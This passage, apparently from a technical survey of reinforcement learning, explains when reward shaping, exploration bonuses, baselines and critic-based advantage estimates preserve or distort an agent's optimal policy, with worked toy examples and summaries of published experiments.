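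When several agents learn together, a nonzero potential at the end of the game can make a bad outcome stable. Grześ uses a two-step game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A mismatch is therefore never an equilibrium, because the first agent would earn more by switching to the safe branch. But if the final state reached by a mismatch has a large enough potential, mismatching becomes an equilibrium.

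### Potentials that change during training

In many methods the potential comes from an estimate that improves as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives such changes if the shaping reward has the form

F_k(s,s') = gamma Phi_{k+1}(s') − Phi_k(s).

Here Phi_k is the potential function when the agent arrives in s, and Phi_{k+1} is the potential function when it arrives in s'. When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward must therefore subtract the potential value used on arrival, even if the potential of that state has since changed. The discounted sum of shaping rewards over an infinite episode is then −Phi_0(s_0), whatever the agent does.

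A program that looks up both terms in the latest potential breaks this pairing. Suppose the potential of B is 2 whenever the agent arrives and 0 whenever it leaves, while all other potentials stay at 0. The agent gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on entering B and loses nothing on leaving. Looping forever is then worth 1.8/(1 − 0.729) = 6.64 and going to the goal is worth 4.05 + 1.8 = 5.85, so the best policy is to loop. With the correct pairing, the agent loses 2 on leaving B, and the returns are again 0 for looping and 4.05 for going to the goal.

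The same applies when a designer fades shaping out with a weight w that falls during training. Bahrpeyma points out that the weight has to go inside the potential, as gamma w_{k+1} Phi(s') − w_k Phi(s), and that multiplying the finished shaping reward by w_k is not enough. Suppose gamma is 0.9, the potentials are 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C, and the designer switches shaping off just after the agent reaches C. With the simple multiplication, the agent keeps a discounted shaping reward of 1.62. With the weight inside the potential, the step into C already uses the new weight of zero, so its discounted shaping reward cancels the one the agent received for reaching B.

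Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent can converge even if its potential does not, contrary to what some researchers had believed. They used a maze with a shortest route of 41 steps, a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a cell, the program drew a new random potential for that cell. One version drew it between 0 and 50, and the other between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal, which tends to reward moving away. They ran each version 100 times for 1,000 episodes. Agents in both versions learned the 41-step route, but took longer than agents without shaping.

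A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a choice of starting values, because values set before training cannot reflect later changes. With several agents, a changing potential can also affect which equilibrium they reach. In a version of the coordination game with a safe payoff of 5, unshaped agents learned the best joint behaviour less than ten per cent of the time, and agents with random potentials learned it more often. No group settled on the mismatch, as the theorem requires, so the set of equilibria stayed the same even though the outcome changed.

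When a potential is computed from the learner's own value estimates or stored data, the shaping terms still cancel along each path, but the shaping reward depends on the learner's history as well as the state of the environment. Any guarantee then applies to a larger process that includes the learner, and Bahrpeyma argues that this does not imply invariance in the original task.

### Relabelling stored experience

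Many algorithms that train neural networks keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. When the potential changes, the shaping rewards in the buffer become out of date, and a programmer may want to recompute them. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to do this, which people often confuse. Consistent relabelling computes both the arrival term and the departure term from the current potential. Mismatched relabelling updates only the arrival term.

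Suppose the potentials at A, B and C in the loop double from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 4. The shaping rewards for the stored transitions are then as follows.

| Stored transition | Old potential | Consistent relabelling | Mismatched relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B to C | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| C to A | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| C to goal | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Discounted total of one lap | 0 | 0 | 2.52 |

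After mismatched relabelling, every lap has a positive return. Looping forever has a value of 2.52/0.271 = 9.30, while going to the goal has a value of 4.05 + 2.52 = 6.57. An agent that learned perfectly from this buffer would circle forever, much like the bicycle.

Consistent relabelling avoids this because, between updates, it amounts to ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. However, each update changes the correct values even though the task stays the same. The correct value of leaving C for the goal was 3 under the old potential and is 1 under the new one, so a network that had learned the old value must learn the new one. The theorem for changing potentials doesn't cover this sequence of different problems.

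Leaving the stored rewards unchanged doesn't fully solve the problem either. The potentials they add and subtract at each state match along the path on which the agent collected them, but a learner combines transitions from many paths. It may join an old transition into C, whose reward adds a potential of 2, to a newer transition out of C, whose reward subtracts a potential of 4.

Published descriptions don't always show which kind of relabelling a method uses. In a 2026 preprint that Bahrpeyma discusses, Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Their program periodically recomputes the rewards in the buffer from the latest potential, and they cite the 2012 theorem as their guarantee. Mismatched relabelling would invalidate the proof, and consistent relabelling would need a different one, so Bahrpeyma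 lists the guarantee as claimed but not verified.

### A guarantee that turned out to be false

One instructive failure involves expert advice. People who know a task can often say which actions are good ("go right or down") but find it harder to express this as a potential. If an expert gives the recommended action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, the difference between them is zero without discounting, so the advice adds no reward. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method that accepts advice as an ordinary reward and automatically translates it into a potential, which became known as dynamic potential-based advice.

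Their agent learns two value functions at once. The main one, Q, learns from the task reward plus shaping. The second, Phi(s,a), learns from the advice with its sign reversed, and its changing estimates serve as the potential. To see why this recovers the advice, write D(s,a) for the advice reward. Once Phi has settled, it satisfies

Phi(s,a) = −D(s,a) + gamma Phi(s',a')

on average, where a' is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives gamma Phi(s',a') − Phi(s,a) = D(s,a). The left-hand side is the shaping reward, so on average the agent receives exactly the reward the expert had in mind.

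Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the method leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Because this potential depends on the action, it lowers the value of different actions by different amounts, so an agent has to add the potential back before comparing them. According to their proof, the amount to add back was the initial potential, Phi₀(s,a), so if Phi started at zero, the agent could choose the action with the highest Q.

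Five years later, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian and colleagues) identified the error. The shaping rewards add up to −Phi₀(s,a) when summed from the first step of training. But the value of an action at a later step t depends on the rewards from t onward, and the shaping rewards over that period add up to −Phi_t(s,a). The agent must therefore add back the current potential, which is no longer zero. If the potential depended only on the state, this correction would be unnecessary, because the values of all actions in a state would shift by the same amount.

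The converse of the 1999 theorem was already a reason to doubt the method, because it rules out any method that can deliver arbitrary rewards to the agent and still preserve the optimal policy in every environment. Suppose the advice is the earlier bonus of 1 for moving from A to B and from B to C. Once Phi has converged, the agent receives those same bonuses on average, so looping earns more than going to the goal, just as it did when the designer added the bonuses directly.

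The original experiments did not expose the problem because they used only helpful advice. In one, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the advice rewarded moves to the right and down. In the other, it had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the advice rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. A bias towards good actions speeds up learning and cannot be seen in the final policy. The grid test seemed to confirm invariance. Over 100 episodes, an agent that received the advice as a plain bonus stopped pursuing the goal, while the agent with the new method learned faster than one without advice. The second value function takes time to converge, which may be why the two advised agents behaved so differently in a short test.

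Behboudian and colleagues therefore tested the 2015 method with bad advice. They used a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3 and a limit of 100 steps per episode, and the advice gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. If the agent receives that advice in full, stepping into the goal from a neighbouring cell gives 1 and ends the episode. Stepping away also gives 1, but the agent can then return and do it again, for a discounted total of about 1.10. In 50 runs, the agent with the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with the best of several learning rates. To rule out too little exploration as the cause, they raised the initial share of random actions from 10 per cent to 30 and then 50 per cent, but the agent still failed. An agent that added back the current potential learned the optimal policy.

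The correction restored the guarantee, but with good advice on the same small grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues trace this to a delay between the two value functions. Because Phi learns from the advice with its sign reversed, it becomes more negative during training. Suppose an advised action has gained 0.5 in Q from shaping, based on an earlier potential of −0.5, and the potential has since fallen to −0.8. Adding the current potential to Q leaves the action 0.3 below its true value, so the correction discourages the behaviour that the expert recommended.

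Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), is the fading method described earlier, in which the advice never enters the reward. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) − xi · Phi(s,a). The minus sign undoes the reversal of the advice. The weight xi starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on both grids and the pole task, though the gain on the small grid was slight.

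This is recovery in the limit, which is weaker than the exact invariance claimed in 2015. Fading was also easier in the experiments than it would be in practice, because Behboudian and colleagues picked the best fading time for each kind of advice (5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good). A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice in advance.

### The same optimum, but different learning

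Even with the ideal potential, V*, an agent may fail to learn within a realistic number of steps. In Müller and Kudenko's experiment on a 25-by-25 grid, a Q-learning agent quickly found the route when its Q-values all started at zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they all started at −1 or at 1. Every suboptimal step receives a negative shaped reward. If the values start at 1, every action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, the agent may settle on the first mediocre action it tries.

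They propose to correct such mismatches by shifting the potential instead of the starting values. Adding the constant b/(gamma − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises each ordinary shaping reward by b. Terminal states stay at zero, so the step that ends an episode gains b/(1 − gamma) instead. In theory the shift changes nothing, since it alters all returns from a given start state by the same amount. In practice, it determines whether the agent's first experiences look good or bad. Müller and Kudenko recommend

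b = (1 − gamma) · Q_init − r,

where Q_init is the initial estimate and r the usual reward per step. With this choice, collecting r forever is worth exactly Q_init in the shaped problem, so an estimate rises only when a step brings more than that.

Tests on the grid with gamma = 0.95 supported the formula. With a reward only at the goal, and starting values of −1, 0 or 1, the agent learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only when b had the recommended value. With a reward of −1 per step, the recommended value was again the only one that led to the optimal route in time, but some of the five runs with that value failed completely. If the table starts at zero, b is 1 and the step that ends an episode gains 1/0.05 = 20. The agent received this extra reward even when an episode stopped at the 250-step limit, and some runs got stuck returning to the place where that had happened.

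Adding an offset cannot fix every flaw in a potential. If the potential is positive, a small improvement can still give a negative shaping reward, because gamma discounts the next state's potential. With gamma = 0.99 and a current potential of 50, any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.5 gives a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the smallest improvement that earns a positive shaping reward no longer depends on where the agent starts.

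They then tested the offset with DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. In Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step, they based the potential on the pole's angle. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster and better than agents without shaping, whereas agents with b above zero scored close to zero. Müller and Kudenko's conference abstract of the same work reverses these signs, but the formula supports the full paper, since a reward of 1 and initial estimates near zero give b = −1. The wrong sign may have done so much damage because it adds a large reward at the end of an episode. With gamma = 0.99, setting b to 1 adds 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls. Balancing the pole forever would earn bonuses of 1 per step with the same discounted value, so the extra rewards total 100 after discounting no matter when the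 pole falls. A perfect learner would therefore gain nothing extra by dropping the pole, but an agent early in training sees only a large reward for doing so.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step. The formula gives b of about 1, and that value produced the best policies over ten runs. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1. All these potentials have the same optimal policy, so the differences come entirely from how the network learns.

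A potential that changes during training makes the network's task even harder, because the values it predicts keep changing. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem for changing potentials does not address this problem. As possible safeguards, Bahrpeyma suggests computing the potential from a slowly updated copy of the network or revising the potential less often than the value estimates, but does not present either as an established solution.

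## Exploration bonuses and how they are corrected

Some tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random may never find any. Designers often add an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for entering rarely visited states or for seeing what a learned model failed to predict. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation because the bonus depends on the agent's own experience and not on the task. Such bonuses are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best.

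### An agent that watches noise

In the three-state loop, gamma is 0.9 and the agent at C can leave for the goal, which gives a reward of 5. Suppose C also has a television that shows random noise, and the agent can spend a step watching it. The bonus is the error of a model that predicts the next observation. As the model learns, its error on ordinary moves shrinks to zero, but no model can predict the noise, so watching continues to earn a bonus of, say, 0.6 per step. Watching forever is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, which is more than the 5 for leaving, so the best policy never leaves.

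Potential-based shaping could not have this effect, because it would add the same total to leaving as to watching. A bonus that the agent can earn only once can also do harm, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out for milestone rewards. Here, watching once and then leaving is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, which is more than the 5 for leaving immediately.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy TV" problem in a simulated maze. The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. A better model would not have solved the problem, because even a perfect one leaves an average bonus equal to the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness.

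Other bonuses reduce the attraction of noise without removing it. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced RND, a bonus based on one network's error in predicting the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The error is large in unfamiliar states, and a television with a few channels soon becomes familiar. But *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that a television with unlimited channels still attracted RND agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, RND agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards improvement in the model's predictions. Pure noise cannot produce such improvement, but an agent could still be drawn to facts that are easy to learn and useless for the task.

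### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its bonuses during an episode and take them back at the last step. They call the method potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). If the episode has N steps, numbered from 0, and F_n is the bonus at step n, the last step carries the charge

F'_{N−1} = −( F₀/gamma^(N−1) + F₁/gamma^(N−2) + … + F_{N−2}/gamma ).

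The divisions make up for discounting, since a late charge counts for less than an early bonus. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this to generalised reward matching (GRM), which can spread the repayment over the episode:

F'_t = F_t − Σ m(t,i) · F_i / gamma^(t−i), summed over i from 0 to t.

Here m(t,i) is the share of bonus i that is subtracted at step t. The shares of each bonus must add up to 1, and none may be subtracted before the agent receives the bonus. A simple version subtracts each bonus after a delay of D steps, or at the last step if that comes sooner. A four-step episode with gamma = 0.9 shows both methods.

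| Step | Original bonus | PBIM | GRM with D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −2.45 | −0.33 |
| Discounted total | 1.93 | 0 | 0 |

PBIM subtracts 1/0.729 + 0.6/0.81 + 0.3/0.9 = 2.45 at the last step. Both methods omit the last step's own bonus because it would be added and subtracted at the same time.

The agent has to choose correctly in the middle of an episode too, so it is not enough for the adjusted rewards to total zero from the start. At step 2, PBIM has yet to subtract the first two bonuses, so the return from the remaining adjusted rewards is −(1/0.81 + 0.6/0.9) = −1.90. Later actions cannot change this value, because PBIM cancels any further bonus as well. The argument assumes that a bonus never depends on later actions. Visit counts and RND satisfy this, but empowerment does not, because it rewards states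 partly according to what the agent can do afterwards.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods in DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. The bonus was alpha divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode. With alpha = 0.025 and gamma = 0.995, delaying the goal by one step reduces its discounted reward by 0.005, while a second visit to the same square earns a bonus of 0.0125. An agent next to the goal therefore maximizes its return by waiting three steps before entering it. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and episodes ended after at most 640 steps.

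The normalised versions in the table subtract the running average of past bonuses from each bonus. Without this subtraction, most steps have a positive bonus and the last step has a large penalty, so the agent may at first learn to avoid places it reaches late in an episode. These are often the places it needs to explore.

| Bonus | Training steps to convergence (millions) | Steps per episode afterwards |
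|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 | 38.0 |

The uncorrected bonus helped the agent find the goal but left it with a slow route. GRM removed most of the delay. PBIM has the same guarantee, yet with one version the agent never learned the task, and with the other it settled on a route about 15 steps longer than with GRM. With a weaker bonus (alpha = 0.005) and gamma = 0.99, the agent never gains by waiting next to the goal, and the final route lengths of all eight agents were within two steps of each other. Each figure seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the grid, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results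 would vary between training runs.

A second test used ten runs per method on a small grid where the agent walks along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. The task doesn't need a bonus, and a Q-learning agent without one found the best route in about 500 episodes. An agent with plain RND took about 4,000 episodes to reach a similar return, and in Forbes and colleagues' earlier version of the experiment it never reached the goal. In the final evaluation, only the agents with no bonus and those with GRM at D = 1 took the best route every time.

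### Removing only the harmful part

Subtracting bonuses at the end of an episode becomes impractical when episodes are long, because the amount subtracted must grow to offset discounting. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried PBIM in Montezuma's Revenge, where an episode could last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99. Over an episode of that length, a bonus from the first step has to be subtracted at more than 10^19 times its original size, compared with at most about 25 times in DoorKey, where gamma was 0.995. In Montezuma's Revenge, these subtractions stopped learning almost at once, and the agent stood still and never scored.

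Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would reverse the ranking of actions. It needs separate estimates of future task reward, V_E and Q_E, and of future bonuses, V_I, all under the current policy. To each bonus F it adds a correction F₂:

F₂ = min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − gamma V_I(s') − F − epsilon) if Q_E < V_E,

F₂ = max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − gamma V_I(s') − F) otherwise,

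where epsilon is a tiny positive number. The first line applies to actions that are worse for the task than the policy's average. If the bonus makes such an action look at least as good as the average, the correction reduces the bonus until the action falls short by epsilon. The second line raises the bonus of an action that is at least as good as the average but would otherwise look worse.

Suppose the agent's policy at C is to leave for the goal, so V_E is 5 and V_I is 0. Watching the television once and then leaving has a task value of 4.5, and the bonus of 0.6 brings it to 5.1. ADOPS adds a correction of −0.1 − epsilon, which makes watching slightly worse than leaving. A bonus of 0.4 would bring the total to only 4.9, so ADOPS would not change it. Payback methods would cancel either bonus in full.

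The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on what Forbes and colleagues call an unstable policy. If the agent already watches forever, V_E is 0 and V_I is 6. The correction then adds 1 to the 5 for leaving. This only ties leaving with watching, so an agent that never leaves has no incentive to start. Any policy that leaves even occasionally makes watching strictly worse, so the second assumption is reasonable for an agent that keeps exploring. Errors in the value estimates are a more serious concern. If the critic put V_E at 4.4 instead of 5, the program would classify watching as good for the task and keep the full 0.6.

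Forbes and colleagues compared the methods in Montezuma's Revenge, using PPO with the RND bonus. They ran most methods 20 times, each version of GRM ten times and each version of PBIM once. GRM worked best with D = 1, but did significantly worse than uncorrected RND both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without it (p = 0.031). All three versions of ADOPS finished with a higher average score than RND. The best one phased in the correction during training, because early value estimates are poor, and it beat RND with p = 0.038. This is weak evidence, because three independent comparisons would produce a result this strong by chance about one time in nine. The advantage over earlier methods with a guarantee was much clearer.

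### Rewarding what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to charging bonuses back at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned keeps its value in later episodes. They extend the state to include the whole history h of the agent's experience and make the potential a function of that history:

F(h_t) = gamma Phi(h_t) − Phi(h_{t−1}).

In this larger problem, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the agent starts out unsure which task it faces, and a policy is a way of learning. The shaping rewards over the agent's lifetime add up to −Phi(h₀), which is the same for every policy, so the best way of learning doesn't change. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only potentials on this extended state guarantee this result in every such problem. The guarantee is exact, but it applies to return averaged over possible tasks, including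 reward lost while exploring. The best learner may therefore stop exploring before it finds the best policy for its particular task.

The exact guarantee is useful in meta-learning, where an outer program searches for good learning algorithms. In one experiment, each algorithm had ten pulls on a machine with two levers, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, assigned at random. The potential was the number of pulls on whichever lever paid out first. Over ten runs, using this potential helped the outer program find the best strategy sooner. When the same count was used as a plain bonus, the program settled on algorithms that kept pulling the first lever to pay out, even if it was the worse one.

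An ordinary agent maximises the return of each episode, so the leftover potential at the end is a problem again. Lidayan and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee for potentials that are bounded and never fall. Because such a potential must eventually level off, for any margin epsilon there is a point in training after which it rises by less than epsilon. From then on, a policy that maximises the shaped return is within epsilon of the best task return. The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes, and it may be after training has ended. The theorem also requires episodes of equal length, so if an episode stops early, the program has to add the shaping rewards for the missing steps to the reward for the last step.

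In one example task, only one of 100 levers gave a task reward, and the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, with gamma = 0.9. Once the agent has tried them all, every pull brings a shaping reward of −10, so the shaping no longer favours any lever. Over 32 runs, DQN agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the lever that gave the task reward. Agents with a bonus for varied choices kept switching away from it.

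Lidayan and colleagues also built a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end. With a strong enough prediction-error bonus, a Q-learning agent reliably ended up watching the television. They replaced the bonus with a fixed potential for unfamiliar states and a rising potential based on the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. In 20 runs, the agent found the reward sooner than without any bonus and did not get stuck. However, they chose by hand which states counted as unfamiliar and which transitions to test, which would be much harder in a larger task.

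### Letting the bonus fade

The simplest correction is to multiply the bonus by a weight that falls to zero, which recovers the best policy only in the limit. Unlike subtracting earlier bonuses from later rewards, this method does not require a particular form of bonus or an accurate critic, but it provides no guarantee about the policy at the moment the bonus disappears.

Suppose the agent at C has learned a value of 6 for watching when the bonus stops. If it has also learned that leaving is worth 5, and its learning rate is 0.1, each step of watching lowers the estimate for watching by one per cent, and the agent leaves after 19 steps. If it has never left and values leaving at 0, a greedy agent will watch forever, because the estimate for watching approaches zero without reaching it. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) identifies the underlying problem, which is that old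 bonuses persist in the value estimates, while a new weight affects only future rewards.

*The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes an agent that avoids this problem by learning separate values for task reward and bonuses. Setting the weight to zero then immediately removes all past bonuses from its decisions. In the example, watching and leaving would tie at 0, and an agent that breaks ties at random would soon find the goal.

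Another option is to adjust the bonus's weight according to the agent's performance. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, on the condition that the policy earns as much task reward as the best possible policy. That maximum is not known in advance, so the method turns the condition into a separate optimisation problem. Forbes and colleagues note that the method comes without a proof that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

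Forbes and colleagues also tested fading in Montezuma's Revenge. They used the linear schedule from PIES but applied the weight directly to the RND bonus, and it reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the weight approached zero and did not recover in the second half, when the agents trained on the task reward alone. Forbes and colleagues attribute the good start to the reduced weight, which suggests that the usual RND bonus was too large. They tried only one rate of decay, so a slower schedule might have done better.

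## Sampling, baselines and critics in gradient and value estimates

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when nobody adds anything to its task reward, because it learns from estimates. Some estimates are correct on average by construction, but others contain a systematic error that engineers accept because it reduces noise or lets them reuse data.

### The basic gradient estimate

The target objective J is an average over episodes, and the policy determines how likely each episode is. Write P(tau) for the probability of an episode tau and G(tau) for its return. Then

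grad J = Σ grad P(tau) · G(tau) = Σ P(tau) · grad log P(tau) · G(tau),

where the sums run over all possible episodes. The second step uses the identity grad log P = grad P / P. It turns the sum into an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by acting.

P(tau) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. This leaves

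grad J = E[ G(tau) · Σ grad log pi(a_t|s_t) ],

with the sum running over the steps of the episode. REINFORCE, an algorithm due to Ronald Williams, computes the quantity in brackets for each episode. Its average is exactly grad J, provided that the current policy generated the episodes. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the more general result behind the formula with advantages. As Liu, in *Policy Gradients*, points out, a change of policy also changes which states the agent visits, yet the estimate needs only the derivatives of the action probabilities.

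Actions X and Y pay 1.0 and 0.8 on average, and the policy picks X with probability p = 0.5. The derivative of log p is 1/p = 2, so trying X gives an average estimate of 2 × 1.0 = 2.0. The derivative of log(1 − p) is −2, so trying Y gives an average estimate of −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. The policy tries both equally often, so the estimates average 0.2, which is the true slope of expected reward with respect to p. But the average estimate from each action is far from 0.2, and the one from Y has the wrong sign.

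### Baselines

Subtracting a baseline reduces this scatter. Let b(s) be any number that depends on the state but not on the action the agent happens to pick. Its average contribution to the gradient is

b(s) · Σ pi(a|s) · grad log pi(a|s) = b(s) · Σ grad pi(a|s) = b(s) · grad 1 = 0,

where the sums run over actions. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The baseline can therefore be badly wrong without adding any bias.

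The baseline may also depend on anything that happened before the action. For example, the rewards already received can serve as a baseline, so the program can weight each action by only the rewards that follow it.

In the example, a baseline of 0.9 changes the average estimates to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for X and −2 × (−0.1) = 0.2 for Y, so the choice of action no longer adds variance. Each reward is still randomly 0.5 above or below its action's average, which contributes a variance of 1. The total variance falls from 4.24 to 1.

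The average return is the constant baseline with the least variance here only because p is 0.5. Liu notes that, in general, the least-variance constant is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared gradient of log pi, which gives rare actions more influence. At p = 0.9, the average return is 0.98, but the least-variance baseline is 0.82. Experiments by Chung and colleagues showed that minimizing variance does not guarantee the best learning.

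A baseline that depends on the chosen action needs a correction. If the program subtracts phi(s,a), the average estimate loses Σ phi(s,a) · grad pi(a|s), which is generally not zero. Tucker and colleagues give the estimator that restores it:

( Â − phi(s,a) ) · grad log pi(a|s) + grad E[ phi(s,a) ],

where  is the estimated advantage and the last average runs over the policy's actions. Suppose phi is 1.0 for X and 0.5 for Y. The first term then averages (1.0 − 1.0) − (0.8 − 0.5) = −0.3, and the correction adds 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 0.2. Without the correction, training would move towards Y. With few actions, a program can compute the correction by summing over them. With continuous actions it needs an approximation of phi that it can average exactly, or a low-noise estimate of the gradient. A perfect phi would remove only the variance that comes from the choice of action, which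 explains why Tucker and colleagues found little benefit over an ordinary baseline.

A baseline can accidentally depend on the action. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) warn against fitting a value function to a batch of data before computing advantages from the same batch. In the extreme case, the value function fits every outcome exactly, so all advantages are zero and the policy stops learning. To avoid this, they update the policy using the old value function, then refit the value function. A group-average baseline that includes the sample's own reward, common in language-model training, has a milder version of this problem.

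### Letting a critic fill in the rest

Even with a good baseline, the rewards of a long episode add up to a noisy return. The k-step estimate described earlier keeps only k observed rewards and uses the critic's value V̂ for everything after them:

Â_k = r_t + gamma r_{t+1} + … + gamma^(k−1) r_{t+k−1} + gamma^k V̂(s_{t+k}) − V̂(s_t).

Write e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) for the critic's error. For a given state and action, the average error of this advantage estimate is

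gamma^k E[ e(s_{t+k}) | s_t, a_t ] − e(s_t).

The second term depends only on the state, so it cancels from the average gradient just as a baseline does. The first term biases the gradient only if the critic's expected error at the later state depends on the action taken now. If the critic overestimates every state's value by 2 and episodes never end, every action's estimate shifts by the same amount and the gradient stays correct.

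When episodes end, the same uniform error can reverse a decision. In the three-state loop with gamma = 0.9, suppose the agent at C nearly always leaves for the goal, which is better than going back to A by 1.355. The critic overrates A, B and C by 2 but correctly gives the finished episode a value of 0. With k = 1, the error adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the estimate for going back and nothing to the estimate for leaving, so going back looks better by 0.445. With k = 3, the agent that went back has returned to C, and the error of 0.729 × 2 = 1.458 still reverses the choice. With k = 4, the agent has almost always reached the goal by the time the sum stops, so the error practically disappears.

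A larger k usually reduces the bias but increases the variance, because the estimate includes more random rewards. Schulman and colleagues warn that bias is more dangerous than variance, because it can make an algorithm converge to a poor solution, or fail to converge, however much data it collects.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Instead of choosing one k, Schulman and colleagues average over all of them and give the k-step estimate a weight of (1 − lambda) · lambda^(k−1), with lambda between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

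 = delta_t + (gamma lambda) delta_{t+1} + (gamma lambda)² delta_{t+2} + …,

where delta_t = r_t + gamma V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t) is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's value of a state and its value one step later plus the reward in between. At lambda = 0 only the one-step estimate remains. At lambda = 1 the critic serves purely as a baseline, so its errors cause no bias.

The temporal-difference error is also a shaped reward, with V̂ as the potential function. At lambda = 1, the later V̂ terms in the discounted sum of these rewards cancel, as in the proof for potential-based shaping, leaving the observed return minus V̂(s_t). A smaller lambda discounts the shaped rewards by gamma times lambda per step, but the shaping term still uses gamma alone, so the V̂ terms no longer cancel.

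*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the remaining error exactly. Apart from the harmless −e(s_t), the critic's error l steps ahead enters the average with weight (1 − lambda) · gamma^l · lambda^(l−1). For a long episode with gamma = 0.99, the weights are as follows.

| lambda | Weight on the error at the next state | Total weight on errors at all later states |
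|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.0495 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total falls slowly, so a common setting such as lambda = 0.95 removes little of the worst-case bias and mostly moves the weight to states further in the future. This shift helps in practice if the present action has little influence on which states the agent reaches by then, because errors that are the same for every action do no harm. In a task where one early choice determines everything that follows, lambda = 0.95 would give much less protection.

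All of this assumes that the critic has the correct value at the terminal state. If it does not, some bias remains even at lambda = 1, just as a nonzero terminal potential can make shaping change the optimal policy.

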